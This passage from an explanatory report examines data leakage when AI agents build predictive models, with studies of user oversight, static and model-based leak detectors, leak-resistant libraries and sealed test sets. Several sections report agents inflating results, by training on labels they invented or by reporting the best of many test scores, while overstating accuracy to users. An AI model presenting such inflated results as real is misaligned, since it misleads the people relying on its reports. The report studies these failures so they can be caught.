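Older collections of tables have the same problem. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models for tabular data, and found leaks in 11. The causes included data preparation mistakes, near-duplicate rows and unsuitable splits. The 11 include well-known datasets on electricity prices and bicycle hire. Another 53 datasets had no such fault but held data collected over time, so they probably needed a split by date, and only 15 came with the timestamps to make one.

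In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) re-examined a popular collection of 44 datasets. They found leaks in three datasets, in addition to the seven that Rubachev and colleagues had already identified. When they removed the leaking columns, every model's score fell, and the models' ranking often changed. They advise checking any dataset on which all models score almost perfectly.

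A benchmark that uses a leaky dataset rewards agents for the wrong behaviour. If it included the clinic's spreadsheet with the follow-up column in both the training and test rows, an agent that used the column would score highest, and one that recognised the leak and dropped the column would score lower despite making the better choice.

Later benchmarks fix parts of this. Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight industrial datasets, including loan defaults and delivery times, and split them all by date. The methods ranked differently than under random splits, and the lead of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, shrank. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, tiny tables, tables with no real prediction task, and datasets with leaks that couldn't be fixed. Of the 104 datasets in AMLB, the AutoML benchmark,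 only 15 met their criteria. They also publish their notes on each dataset and maintain the benchmark, so that faults found later can be corrected.

TabArena's first version includes only datasets for which a random split is appropriate. This restriction makes its scores more trustworthy but excludes tables like the clinic's, which have repeat patients and a date on every row.

### Grading the agent's own estimate

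MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench and TabArena don't compare the score an agent reports with the score its model gets on new cases, which is the comparison the clinic manager needs. MLE-bench could easily add it by having the agent submit its expected test score and subtracting the actual score. Averaged over many competitions that use the same measure, the difference would show how far the agent tends to overstate its results. Bertran, Aaron Roth and Wu did compare validation scores with scores on untouched rows, but in their ladder experiments a program outside the agent's control calculated both.

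The nearest substitute for a direct measure of an agent's validation is the gap Brilliantov and colleagues report between the submission an agent chose and the one with its best test score. The gap was 6.8 percentile points for agents that started afresh on every attempt and 1.9 points for agents that worked in a single long session.

Adding agents made it harder to choose the best submission. On average across 14 competitions, a single session chose a submission at the 66.5th percentile, while its best was at the 69.3rd. Three agents working in parallel and messaging each other produced a best submission that was nearly as good, at the 68.6th percentile, but the one they chose was at the 58.9th.

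Part of any such gap comes from luck with the test rows, and the rest measures only whether the agent ranked its scripts correctly. The gap would be zero for the agent that saw AUCs of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94.

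## What non-experts notice and what they miss

A clinic manager who can't read code has only the agent's messages, its report and its score to go on. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display of the agent's work helps. In the study, 15 people used an agent to build predictive models. Six were experts, with more than five years of computer science training or experience of developing agents. The other nine counted as novices, although one had a background in statistics and may well have known how to test a model.

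Each participant used one of three displays, with five people per display:

- Raw logs showed the agent's code, reasoning and messages as they appeared.
- Summaries described the agent's steps at three levels of detail and flagged suspicious ones. To correct a step, participants had to find the relevant file and write their own instructions.
- MUSE flagged steps in the same way, but participants could also click to get an explanation, choose a suggested correction or have a result checked.

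Participants had 30 minutes for each of two Kaggle tasks, such as predicting delivery times or which customers would cancel a subscription. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 for one task and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the other. A task counted as a success if the participant had a working pipeline in time and the researchers found no mistakes in it.

| | Raw logs | Summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
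| Successful tasks, everyone | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Successful tasks, novices only | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average minutes per task | 26.2 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Average confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Warnings shown | none | 39 | 36 |
| Average number of warnings fixed | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The success rates are weak evidence of who can catch a mistake. All seven failures came from novices who hit the 30-minute limit, so most were probably unfinished pipelines rather than finished ones with a hidden fault.

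Participants' confidence did not match their success. People with summaries succeeded as often as people with MUSE but were far less confident. They were even less confident than people with raw logs. (The paper doesn't label the three confidence averages, so this comparison assumes that they are listed in the same order as the displays.) Perhaps people felt uneasy when they couldn't easily resolve warnings and relieved when they had buttons to do so. With five people per display, one or two unusual participants could also have shifted an average.

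One of MUSE's checks can raise a user's confidence without good reason. In the paper's invented example, a sales manager sees that a forecasting model has an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and asks MUSE to verify it. MUSE recalculates the number from the same files, which reassures him. But if a leak had inflated the score, the recalculation would have given the same inflated number.

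### The warnings people acted on

A language model issued the warnings, following a list of rules that Chen and colleagues had drawn up from 20 MLE-bench tasks. Of the warnings, 56% concerned unverified assumptions about what a column contains, 16% concerned missing data that the agent had not inspected, and 12% concerned scoring on a single split. The last figure is weak evidence of agents' habits, because the researchers had instructed this agent to use a single split to save time.

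A warning didn't necessarily mean a serious mistake. If the averages in the table are per person, MUSE's users fixed about 14 of their 36 warnings, yet nine of their ten pipelines passed the researchers' inspection.

Participants asked for corrections seven times after warnings about validation, such as the one about a single split. After warnings about what columns meant or about the subject matter, they asked for only two corrections and raised one question, although assumptions about columns were the most common problem. They were therefore more likely to fix the less dangerous fault, since a wrong assumption about a column can make a score worthless, while a single split makes it less precise.

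Non-experts are supposed to know their data and not statistics, so this result seems the wrong way round. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act when a warning comes with a clear fix. Anyone can approve "Use cross-validation" without understanding it, but a question about a column needs an answer. Another likely reason is that the participants didn't know these columns. They came from fields such as architecture, finance and botany, and the researchers gave them datasets on deliveries and subscriptions. A clinic manager who has worked with the appointment records for years might do much better, but the study didn't test anyone in that position.

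Suppose the agent shows the manager two warnings:

1. "The model uses the follow-up column. Do staff fill it in before or after the appointment?"
2. "The script calculates each patient's rate of missed appointments before splitting the rows. Should it do this inside each fold?"

The manager can answer the first question immediately, and the answer removes the worst leak in the spreadsheet. The second question is also about a leak, but knowing what a missed appointment is doesn't help to answer it, so the agent should settle it itself.

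Non-experts may also ignore a warning because of how it is worded. The manager would probably have ignored the first warning if it had read "unverified schema assumption in follow_up_status". In Zhang and Coston's tests, language models often produced warnings that a model had the wrong target, but in terms that a non-expert might not follow. *EasyClassifier* (2026), a tool for researchers who know their field but don't program, instead has the user answer one question at a time and explains in plain words which score to report.

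### Eleven leaky models that nobody questioned

The most direct evidence on what users miss comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). In the study, five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers at a large technology company each had 30 minutes to build a model with GitHub Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was to predict which employees would leave, but the written instructions noted that the dataset had no column recording who had left.

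In pilot runs, an agent that received only the instructions produced a leak like this:

1. It invented a rule for who leaves, for example that long hours and little contact with colleagues raise the risk.
2. It applied the rule to the columns on hours and contacts, and labelled the employees with the highest risk as leavers.
3. It trained a model to predict those labels from the same columns.
4. The model recovered the rule and scored about 90% or more.

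The score shows only that a model can rediscover a formula that the agent made up. It contains no information about real departures.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had this leak, and none of the 11 people noticed it. Seven of the nine self-rated novices and four of the six self-rated experts ended up with a leaky model, so expertise helped less than one might expect. One data scientist with over ten years' experience, who explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," handed everything to the agent and ran out of time to review the work.

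However, zero out of 11 is not a fair catch rate, because the 11 exclude anyone who spotted the leak and fixed it. Two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed the leak or deliberately avoided it.

Asking agents to check their work didn't help. One designer asked whether the prototype met all the requirements, and a software engineer had several agents criticise each other's work. Both submitted complete notebooks with the leak still in them. The designer's question was about completeness, which doesn't rule out a leak. The language model that Ma and colleagues used for preliminary grading also missed some of the leaks, and human graders corrected these errors.

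Confidence was again a poor guide to the quality of people's work. People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (rank correlation 0.68), but graders did not rate their notebooks significantly higher. The participants who understood their own models best finished less than half as much of the task as the others.

These numbers don't show how often agents cause leakage in general, because the researchers chose a task on which the agent does so by default. The company normally gives job applicants several days to complete the task. The clinic's spreadsheet records who missed an appointment, so this particular leak wouldn't arise there. It could arise if the manager asked which patients are "unreliable" or likely to switch to another clinic, because the agent would have to invent the label.

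Earlier studies of adults, summarised in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), also found that non-experts trusted their models more than experts did and sometimes treated accuracy as the only measure that mattered. Practice with chatbots may not be enough to correct this overconfidence. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students who did data science homework with Google's Gemini. Experience with programming and data science predicted higher grades, but familiarity with language models did not. The students often missed chances to have Gemini explain or evaluate their work.

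### Reading a plan and reading a result

After the attrition task, the same 20 professionals worked without AI to find faults in another analysis, meant to identify which employees were adopting Copilot. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects in it. Participants first edited a written plan and then criticised a finished notebook.

They were fairly good at finding bad decisions that the text stated openly. Fourteen objected that the analysis left out employees who had never used Copilot, which makes it impossible to calculate an adoption rate. Twelve objected that it measured adoption in only one way. But nobody noticed that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text, or that the write-up never mentioned that the correlations were practically zero. To find these problems, a reader had to compare the text with the code or the output.

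Both the plan and the notebook left out non-users. Twelve people raised the problem when editing the plan, but only five did when they later reviewed the notebook. Some may have seen no need to repeat the objection, though people raised two other defects nearly as often in the second review as in the first. The clinic manager would probably catch more by asking for a plain-language plan before the agent writes any code.

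But the agent may not follow the plan. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of eyesight in patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In nine of the 27 runs, the model wrote its own plan before starting the analysis. The two best plans led to the worst results. One script crashed because it treated eyesight as categories, although its plan had called for a number. The other included the number of injections as a predictor, which its plan had ruled out.

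Repeating the analysis wouldn't necessarily reveal a mistake either. Seven of those nine runs lost the same 184 cases, leaving 5,794 instead of 5,978. In the six runs that Wu and colleagues traced, the same error at the boundary of the selection rule caused the loss. A doctor who knew how many cases should qualify could have caught the error from the total.

In another run, the user had no such clue. The code split patients' follow-up into too many rows, which raised the model's concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance is similar to AUC, but measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon something happens to them. The researchers judged the error impossible to detect from the output alone. They could compare the concordance with a published value, but someone doing a new analysis would not have one.

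### Where knowledge of the subject helps

Doctors are already using AI to write software that they may not be able to explain. *The VIBE-HI framework* gives examples, including a published surgical nomogram, which estimates a patient's risk. But medical studies of this approach have mostly tested the language model, not the doctor.

In the best-known kind of test, researchers set up the problem before giving it to the assistant. Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies*, uploaded four clinical datasets to ChatGPT and asked it to choose and fit a model. Its AUCs were within about 0.01 of a data scientist's, and each dataset took less than five minutes. However, the researchers wrote the prompts, supplied separate training and test data, and withheld the test labels. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026), in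 *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, likewise specified the split when they asked eight language models for code to predict preterm birth and other outcomes. A doctor working alone with a spreadsheet would have to write the prompts, split the data and withhold the test labels correctly.

One of ChatGPT's four models screened for cancer of the oesophagus and serious early changes, which about 2% of the people in the test data had. Its accuracy was 98.5%, and its AUC of 0.979 was slightly above that of the original study. But it identified only 46% of the people with disease, compared with 94.5% for the published model. The difference is probably mostly due to the cut-off between a positive and a negative result, and the data scientist's version had the same weakness. A doctor could find this weakness by asking how many cancers the model misses,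 even without knowing about cut-offs.

The table shows how the same reasoning applies to the clinic, assuming the agent's report includes the number of rows, the number of patients, and the most influential columns.

| Mistake | What might alert the manager | Can the manager catch it from the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the follow-up column | A column that staff fill in later is the most influential | Yes |
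| The agent counts late cancellations as missed appointments | The share of missed appointments is well above the usual 20% | Yes |
| Data cleaning removes many appointments | The total is lower than the clinic's own records | Yes |
| The same patients are in the training and test data | Nothing, unless the report describes the split | Only with the right question |
| The agent reports the best of 200 models | Nothing, unless the report says how many it tried | Only with the right question |
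| The agent chooses columns before splitting the rows | Nothing | No |
| The scoring code has a bug | An impossible or perfect score, in extreme cases | Rarely |

Non-experts therefore have the best chance of catching target leakage, the kind that can do the most damage. But the attrition study shows that people can miss it even when the instructions mention the problem. Afterwards, eight of the 20 participants couldn't say whether the dataset recorded who had left.

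### The trial that nobody has run

No trial has yet measured how often non-experts accept a leaky model from an agent. The attrition study comes closest, but its participants worked at a technology company on an unusual task. Tools that search code for leakage have had even less testing with users, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), for instance, had three student testers. A suitable trial could work like this:

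1. Recruit people who can't code but know a particular kind of record well, such as clinic managers, and use that kind of data.
2. Have an agent build several models. Some are sound, and each of the others has one planted fault: a column that staff fill in too late, patients shared between training and test data, columns chosen before the split, or a score picked from many attempts.
3. Give every participant one model at random. Half get the agent's usual report, and half get a report that also asks plain questions about the columns and the purpose of the model.
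4. Ask participants whether they would use the model, how accurate they expect it to be on new cases, and why.
5. Compare their expectations with the model's score on labelled data that neither they nor the agent can see.

Studies that test whether non-experts notice leakage need to include sound models as well as leaky ones, because a participant who rejects every model would otherwise appear to catch every leak. They also need to record why participants reject a model, since someone might reject a leaky one for an unrelated reason.

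Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Suppose 20% of people catch a planted fault with the usual report and 40% catch it with the extra questions. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 80 people with faulty models in each group. Chen and colleagues had five people per display. Measuring each kind of fault separately would take even more people, but it would be worth doing. Questions about columns should help people catch a late column but do little to help them catch a leak caused by the order of steps in the code.

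## Finding leakage in code and logs

A clinic manager who can't read code can have another program check it for leakage. The fastest checkers use *static analysis*, which means examining code without running it. They trace where each table in a script came from, which steps changed it, and which model used it.

### Tracing data from the split to the model

The analyser in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, which Trofimova and colleagues later ran on agents' submissions, starts with how each operation treats the rows:

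- Filling gaps with a fixed value handles each row separately, so it can't carry information from one row to another.
- Calculating an average or choosing columns combines many rows, so information from test rows can reach training rows.
- Oversampling copies rows, so the same appointment can end up on both sides of a later split.

The researchers labelled the functions of popular Python libraries in this way by hand.

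Next, the analyser identifies which tables are *related*, meaning that they share rows or that the script made one from the other. It treats the two halves of a split as unrelated, unless the script copied rows before splitting. Because the same functions score models on validation and test data, the analyser uses a rule of thumb to distinguish them. It treats a table as validation data if the script scores models on it more than once, and as test data if the script does so only once.

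The analyser then applies a rule for each kind of leakage:

- **Overlap:** a model's training data is related to all the data that the script scores it on.
- **Preprocessing:** a step that combines rows has carried information from the scoring data into the training data.
- **Repeated test use:** the script scores its models, but none of them on data that it uses only once.

This short script, adapted from the paper's example to fit the clinic, breaks all three rules:

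```python
X_all, y = load_appointments()

select = SelectPercentile(chi2, percentile=50)
X = select.fit_transform(X_all, y)                          # A
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)

logistic = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
forest = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X, y)                 # B

print(logistic.score(X_test, y_test))                       # C
print(forest.score(X_test, y_test))
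```

Line A uses every row to choose the half of the columns most closely associated with missed appointments. The rows that later become the test set therefore influence `X_train`, and the analyser reports preprocessing leakage. Line B trains the random forest on `X`, which still contains the test rows. The analyser reports overlap because the script made `X_test` from `X`. From line C on, the script scores both models on `X_test`, which makes `X_test` validation data. The script has no other scoring data, so the analyser reports repeated test use.

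The corrected version splits the rows twice before doing anything else:

```python
X_rest, X_test, y_rest, y_test = train_test_split(X_all, y)
X_train, X_val, y_train, y_val = train_test_split(X_rest, y_rest)

select = SelectPercentile(chi2, percentile=50).fit(X_train, y_train)
train, val, test = [select.transform(t) for t in (X_train, X_val, X_test)]

models = [LogisticRegression(), RandomForestClassifier()]
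best = max(models, key=lambda m: m.fit(train, y_train).score(val, y_val))
print(best.score(test, y_test))
```

This script follows all three rules, but its final score is still far too high if `X_all` includes the follow-up column. The random splits also put the same patients in all three sets. The rules don't cover this because they are meant for splits that are already suitable.

### How well the analyser works

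To test the analyser, one of the researchers read 100 random notebooks from GitHub and marked the leaks by hand. The analyser could process 94 of them. It gave 41 warnings, of which 40 were right. It missed 19 of the 59 leaks, most often because a notebook used a library that it didn't cover. It was weakest on repeated use of test data, where it found about three in five leaks.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.9%, counting three checks per notebook. Most of those checks had no leakage to find, so an analyser that never gave a warning would still have scored 79%.

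People also make mistakes when looking for leaks. When one researcher's hand-marked leaks disagreed with the analyser's results, a second researcher helped resolve the difference, and they found that the first had been wrong about seven notebooks. They rechecked only the disagreements, so these figures leave out any leak that both the first researcher and the analyser missed.

In the full survey of 107,603 GitHub notebooks, the analyser flagged leakage in 29.6%. The true share is probably higher, since 40 of the 100 notebooks checked by hand had a leak. Repeated test use was the most common warning (18.5% of notebooks), followed by preprocessing leakage (12.3%) and overlap (6.5%). Even among tutorials, 16.2% had at least one warning. About 56% of notebooks for two popular Kaggle competitions had preprocessing leakage, so language models have had many examples of it to copy.

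These leaks are tedious to find by eye. On average, 293 lines of code separated the leaking step from the line that trained the model. The analyser took about three seconds per notebook.

A warning doesn't show how far off the score is. When the researchers experimented with notebooks from their collection, the leaks often made little or no difference to accuracy. Scaling was among the most common causes of preprocessing warnings, but it was nearly harmless in Roth's experiments. Using the test labels to choose columns triggers the same warning but can distort the score far more.

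For code written by agents, the analyser's main weakness is that it examines one file at a time. If an agent writes 200 scripts that each score one model once on the same test rows, every script passes, even if the agent then reports the best of the 200 scores. The analyser can also miss a problem when a script saves a table to a file and loads it again, which an agent might do for ordinary reasons.

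### LeakageDetector

*LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) is a plugin that runs this analyser from a button in PyCharm, a program for writing Python. It highlights the suspect lines, describes the leak in plain language and offers a "quick fix".

The plugin's fixes are incomplete. For repeated test use, it gives `X_test a different name each time it appears and adds a note to load new test data. An agent could respond by loading the same file under each name. The leak would remain, and the analyser might no longer detect that the tables hold the same data.

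Eight volunteers with one to six years of machine learning experience tried the plugin after an hour-long tutorial on leakage. Most were satisfied with it, though one was less happy with the quick fixes. AlOmar and colleagues didn't measure whether the volunteers found more leaks with the plugin or repaired them correctly, and they relied on the 2022 paper for the analyser's accuracy. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the plugin would help a clinic manager, who wouldn't have had the tutorial and would have no reason to open PyCharm.

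A later version, *LeakageDetector 2.0*, works on notebooks and can also use a language model to suggest corrections. Two of the three corrected scripts printed in the paper contain new errors. One script splits a table that it hasn't created yet. The other scores the final model on new rows without removing the columns the model doesn't use. Both errors would stop the script rather than produce a wrong score.

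### Asking a language model to check the code

A language model doesn't need a hand-labelled list of functions, so it can also check code that uses unfamiliar libraries. The agent *MLE-STAR* has such a check built in, and applies it to every script before running it:

1. A language model copies out the part of the script that prepares the data.
2. A second request asks whether that part leaks and, if so, for a corrected version.
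3. The system puts the corrected part back into the script.

In the paper's example, the check corrected a script that had joined the training and test tables before filling gaps.

The evidence that the checker helps comes from one Kaggle competition, about passengers on a fictional spaceship. With the checker switched off, a round of changes raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The language model had calculated new features from the label, which the test rows don't have. In a separate comparison, the complete system scored 80.9% on the same competition.

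This illustrates the damage a leak can do, since an agent that looked only at the validation score would have kept the worse script. It is much weaker evidence of how well the checker works, because one competition can't show how often the checker misses a leak or changes code that was fine. The checker also reads only the data preparation code, so it would not detect an agent choosing between finished models by their test scores.

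Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, counted both misses and false alarms. They collected 1,904 snippets of Kaggle code and found leakage in 115 of them, or 6%. They tested two detection methods on 381 of the snippets. In the first, they trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on labelled examples. In the second, they gave GPT a definition of leakage, with or without a few examples, and asked it whether each snippet had leakage.

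| Method | Warnings that were right | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, trained on 1,523 labelled snippets | 83% | 64% |
| CodeBERT, trained on about 700 snippets chosen by active learning | 86% | 70% |
| GPT, no examples | 6% | 38% |
| GPT, three examples of each kind | 19% | 52% |
| GPT, five examples of each kind | 10% | 66% |

In *active learning*, the model repeatedly picks the snippets it is least sure about, and a person labels them. This halved the labelling work here. GPT without examples did no better than flagging snippets at random, which would be right 6% of the time because 6% of the snippets contained leakage.

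The comparison probably overstates how well the trained detectors perform. Programmers copy a lot of machine learning code from each other, so a random split may have put near-identical snippets in both the training and test sets. The active learning also stopped once its score no longer improved. Alturayeif and Hassine say they did not use the test set for such decisions, but they don't describe a validation set on which they could have computed the score.

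GPT's poor result is also out of date. The paper cites a 2023 report for the model, and current models are far better at reading code. But any model would still have some difficulty, because each snippet came without the rest of its script, and a leak often depends on statements hundreds of lines apart. Nobody can tell from `scaler.fit(X)` alone whether `X` includes the test rows. Alturayeif and Hassine said they didn't compare their detectors with static analysis because existing tools were unavailable, but the 2022 team had put its analyser on GitHub.

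### Auditing the whole record

When an agent has tried 200 models, its final script may contain only the one it chose. The log, if someone has kept it, also records the other 199. Luo and colleagues, who ran the experiments on AI scientist systems, tested how much such records help an auditor.

The test used 200 research projects for each of four faults, and half of each set had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited the projects using either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. It had to answer yes or no and quote its evidence. In the table, "found" is the share of faulty projects it flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects it flagged.

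| Fault | Paper alone: accuracy | Found | False alarms | With logs and code: accuracy | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Misuse of a metric | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the experiment with the best test score | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

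The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. With the logs and code as well, it did much better on every fault, most of all on leakage. The experiment always added the logs and code together, so the table doesn't show which helped more.

Neither system had trained on the test data, so Luo and colleagues created the leaky projects themselves. They changed the code to include the test set in the training set, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they didn't, the papers contained no sign of the leakage, and an auditor that read only the papers was bound to have an accuracy near 50%. Training on the whole test set is also very blatant leakage. An auditor that catches it 83% of the time might do worse on subtler mistakes, such as preprocessing the training data with an average that includes test rows.

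Selective reporting was the hardest fault to detect with the full record, and the published instructions may be part of the reason. They describe selective reporting at length, but the question that follows is "Does the paper involve data leakage?", which looks like a copying error. If the auditor received the same text, it was asked about leakage instead of selective reporting.

False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half the projects were faulty. Suppose 10 of every 100 models that agents build for clinics have a leak. An auditor with the same error rates would flag about 8 of those 10 and 20 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right. The quoted evidence helps because someone who can program could check a few lines much faster than the whole script. A manager could at least ask the agent to save its code and complete log, then give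 both to a different language model in a new session.

### Libraries that make some errors hard to write

A library can be designed so that leaky code is awkward to write or doesn't run, whereas checking finds a leak only after someone has written it.

The best-known example is scikit-learn's `Pipeline`, which fits preprocessing steps on only the training folds during cross-validation. But it protects only the steps that the programmer puts inside it. In the 2022 survey, 5.5% of the GitHub notebooks used pipelines, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, often because some preprocessing happened outside the pipeline.

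Sometimes the programmer has little choice but to process data before the pipeline begins. According to Ovcharenko and colleagues, a scikit-learn pipeline can only apply a sequence of steps to a single table with a fixed number of rows. If the clinic kept its patients' details and appointments in separate tables, the agent would have to join them, and do any filtering or summarizing of each patient's history, before running the pipeline.

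DataOps, a newer feature of the Python library skrub, removes this limit. It records joins, filters and summaries as parts of one large pipeline, which a program can fit on training data and then apply to new data. More of the data preparation can therefore be fitted without the test data. An agent can still cause leakage by calculating something from all the rows before the pipeline starts. Ovcharenko and colleagues build their own system on DataOps but don't test whether it reduces leakage.

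Neither tool stops anyone from scoring 200 models on the test set and reporting the best, which was among the most harmful mistakes in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. R's tidymodels comes closer, with a function meant for a single final test, but users can ignore it. Roth wrote a library that refuses a second test. For the clinic, it would work like this:

```python
s = ml.split(appointments, target="missed", seed=42)

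for method in ["logistic", "rf"]:
    model = ml.fit(s.train, "missed", algorithm=method, seed=42)
    print(ml.evaluate(model, s.valid))     # allowed any number of times

best = ml.fit(s.dev, "missed", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.assess(best, test=s.test)               # allowed once
ml.assess(best, test=s.test)               # stops with an error
```

`split` divides the rows and records which set each table belongs to. `fit` rejects the test set and any table that didn't come from `split`, and it preprocesses the data separately in each fold. `evaluate` accepts validation data but not test data. The final model trains on `s.dev`, which combines the training and validation rows, and `assess` scores it on the test rows. After that, the library treats the test set as used up.

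Roth lists several gaps, and some of them are wide enough for an agent to fall through by accident:

- The record lasts for one session. AIDE and similar agents run each script separately, so every script could get its own "single" test score on the same rows.
- The `predict` function works on any data, any number of times. An agent could predict the test rows and calculate the accuracy itself in one more line.
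- The library can't detect what happened before the split, so a programmer could still choose columns using all the rows and call `split` afterwards.
- It has separate functions for splitting by group and by date, but the programmer has to know that the data need them.

Roth leaves it to a later study to test whether the library reduces mistakes in practice. The rule would probably work better for an agent if a separate program held the test rows and did the counting.

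The R package *bioLeak* combines restrictions of this kind with checks on the data. In a demonstration, these checks found many near-duplicate samples in different studies, so even holding out entire studies did not keep the training and test data independent. The package also checks for columns that predict the outcome suspiciously well. Examining several columns together exposed planted leaks that the single-column check had missed. Reading the code would not have revealed these problems, because the code is the same whether or not two rows describe the same sample.

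### When staff filled in a column

The clinic's follow-up column is hard to catch for the same reason. Two scripts might differ only in a column name, with one using the number of days between booking and appointment and the other using the outcome of the follow-up call. Both scripts load the column, split the rows and fit the model in the same way, so a static analyser has to treat them alike. So does Roth's library, which Roth says cannot detect a column that encodes the target under another name.

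A language model has a little more information to use, because it might guess what a column name like `follow_up_call` means. In the LeakBench tests, the September models left out the late columns once they had a rule about timing. But hospital and clinic systems often export columns with names like `status_2`, and the script doesn't show when a receptionist filled that column in.

The missing information has to come from the manager or from the records system. *Leakage in data mining* proposed a way to use it in 2012. According to Alturayeif and Hassine's summary, the method tags data by whether they are legitimate for predicting the target, then trains only on the legitimate data. For the clinic, the manager could write a short list of what each column means and when staff fill it in. A program could then reject any script that uses a column filled in after the moment of prediction. If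 the booking system logs the time of every change, the program could also check the manager's list against the log, and catch a column that staff are supposed to complete at booking but usually fill in the day after.

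## Testing a finished model before it is used

Reading an agent's code can reveal a leak, but it doesn't show the clinic manager how accurate the model will be. To measure that, someone other than the agent has to score the model on appointments the agent has never seen.

### A sealed test set

A *sealed test set* is labelled data that someone else holds for the final score and that neither the agent nor its user can see. Kaggle competitions work this way. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in most research the person building the model has the entire dataset, which is often how leakage happens. The clinic could copy Kaggle by asking whoever runs its booking system to export the appointments in two parts and give the manager only the first. The holder of a sealed set returns a single score at the end, whereas the hidden scoring in AIRA2 returned a score for every script during the search.

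The manager wants to predict future appointments, so the holder should keep the most recent ones, perhaps the last 2,000. If the model will also be used on new patients, the holder should report a separate score for patients who don't appear in the data given to the agent.

The test rows must also contain only what staff knew when they would have needed the prediction. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of medical tasks for agents, the agent gets labelled records for training and validation and must predict diagnoses for other patients. The benchmark withholds those patients' labels and deletes every event after the prediction time. It also keeps only the first prediction time for each test patient, so that no later record can reveal an earlier outcome. At the clinic, a July entry that reads "rebooked after missing June" would reveal the June outcome.

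The holder should use the sealed set only once, because a second score on it, after the agent has revised the model, would have selection bias. A revised model needs to be tested on new rows, which the clinic collects every week.

Setting rows aside leaves fewer for building the model, but it gives the manager a performance estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's code. Some statisticians would object to this. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of published advice, reports that experts discourage splitting the data and often recommend cross-validation or similar methods, which use every row. That advice is sensible when a competent analyst writes the cross-validation code, but here the agent writes it.

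### How many cases the test needs

For a model with true accuracy p, the number of independent cases needed for a 95% margin of error d is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of three percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 cases. A margin of two points requires 1,537 cases, and a margin of one point requires 6,147.

The clinic needs more than that because of its repeat patients. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by a *design effect*. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses this formula by Kerry and Bland:

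DE = 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1)

For the clinic, m is the average number of appointments per patient, and cv is the standard deviation of that number divided by m. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly the model tends to be either right about all of a patient's appointments or wrong about all of them. If m is 3.3, cv is 0.6 and ρ is 0.2 (the last two are guesses), the design effect is 1.7 and the test needs about 1,160 appointments. If ρ were 1 and every patient had the same number of appointments, the design effect would equal m, and the clinic would need 683 patients.

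When the outcome is rare, the number of cases with the outcome matters more than the total number of cases. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 cases with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. At the clinic, 500 appointments would include about 100 missed ones. If an outcome occurs 2% of the time, getting 100 cases would take about 5,000 rows.

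Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary. They recommend calculating the required sample size separately for each model and provide software to do so. For a tool that predicts falls and fractures in older people, *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* reports that at least 10,882 people were needed, of whom 523 would have the outcome.

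The manager needs more data to measure what share of missed appointments the model identifies, because only the missed ones count. A test with 683 appointments includes about 137 of them. If the model identifies half of those, the margin of error is eight points, even before correcting for repeat patients. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 5,300 appointments.

It is also hard to check a model's *calibration*, or how closely its predicted risks match actual rates, on a small test set. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% miss their appointments. Riley and colleagues simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 people. Among people with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

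### Shuffling the labels

A sealed test shows that a score was too high but not why. One way to look for a fault in the pipeline is to shuffle the label column, so that each appointment gets another's outcome, and rerun everything. A sound pipeline can't predict shuffled labels, so the AUC should be about 0.5. Accuracy is less useful here because it could stay at 80%.
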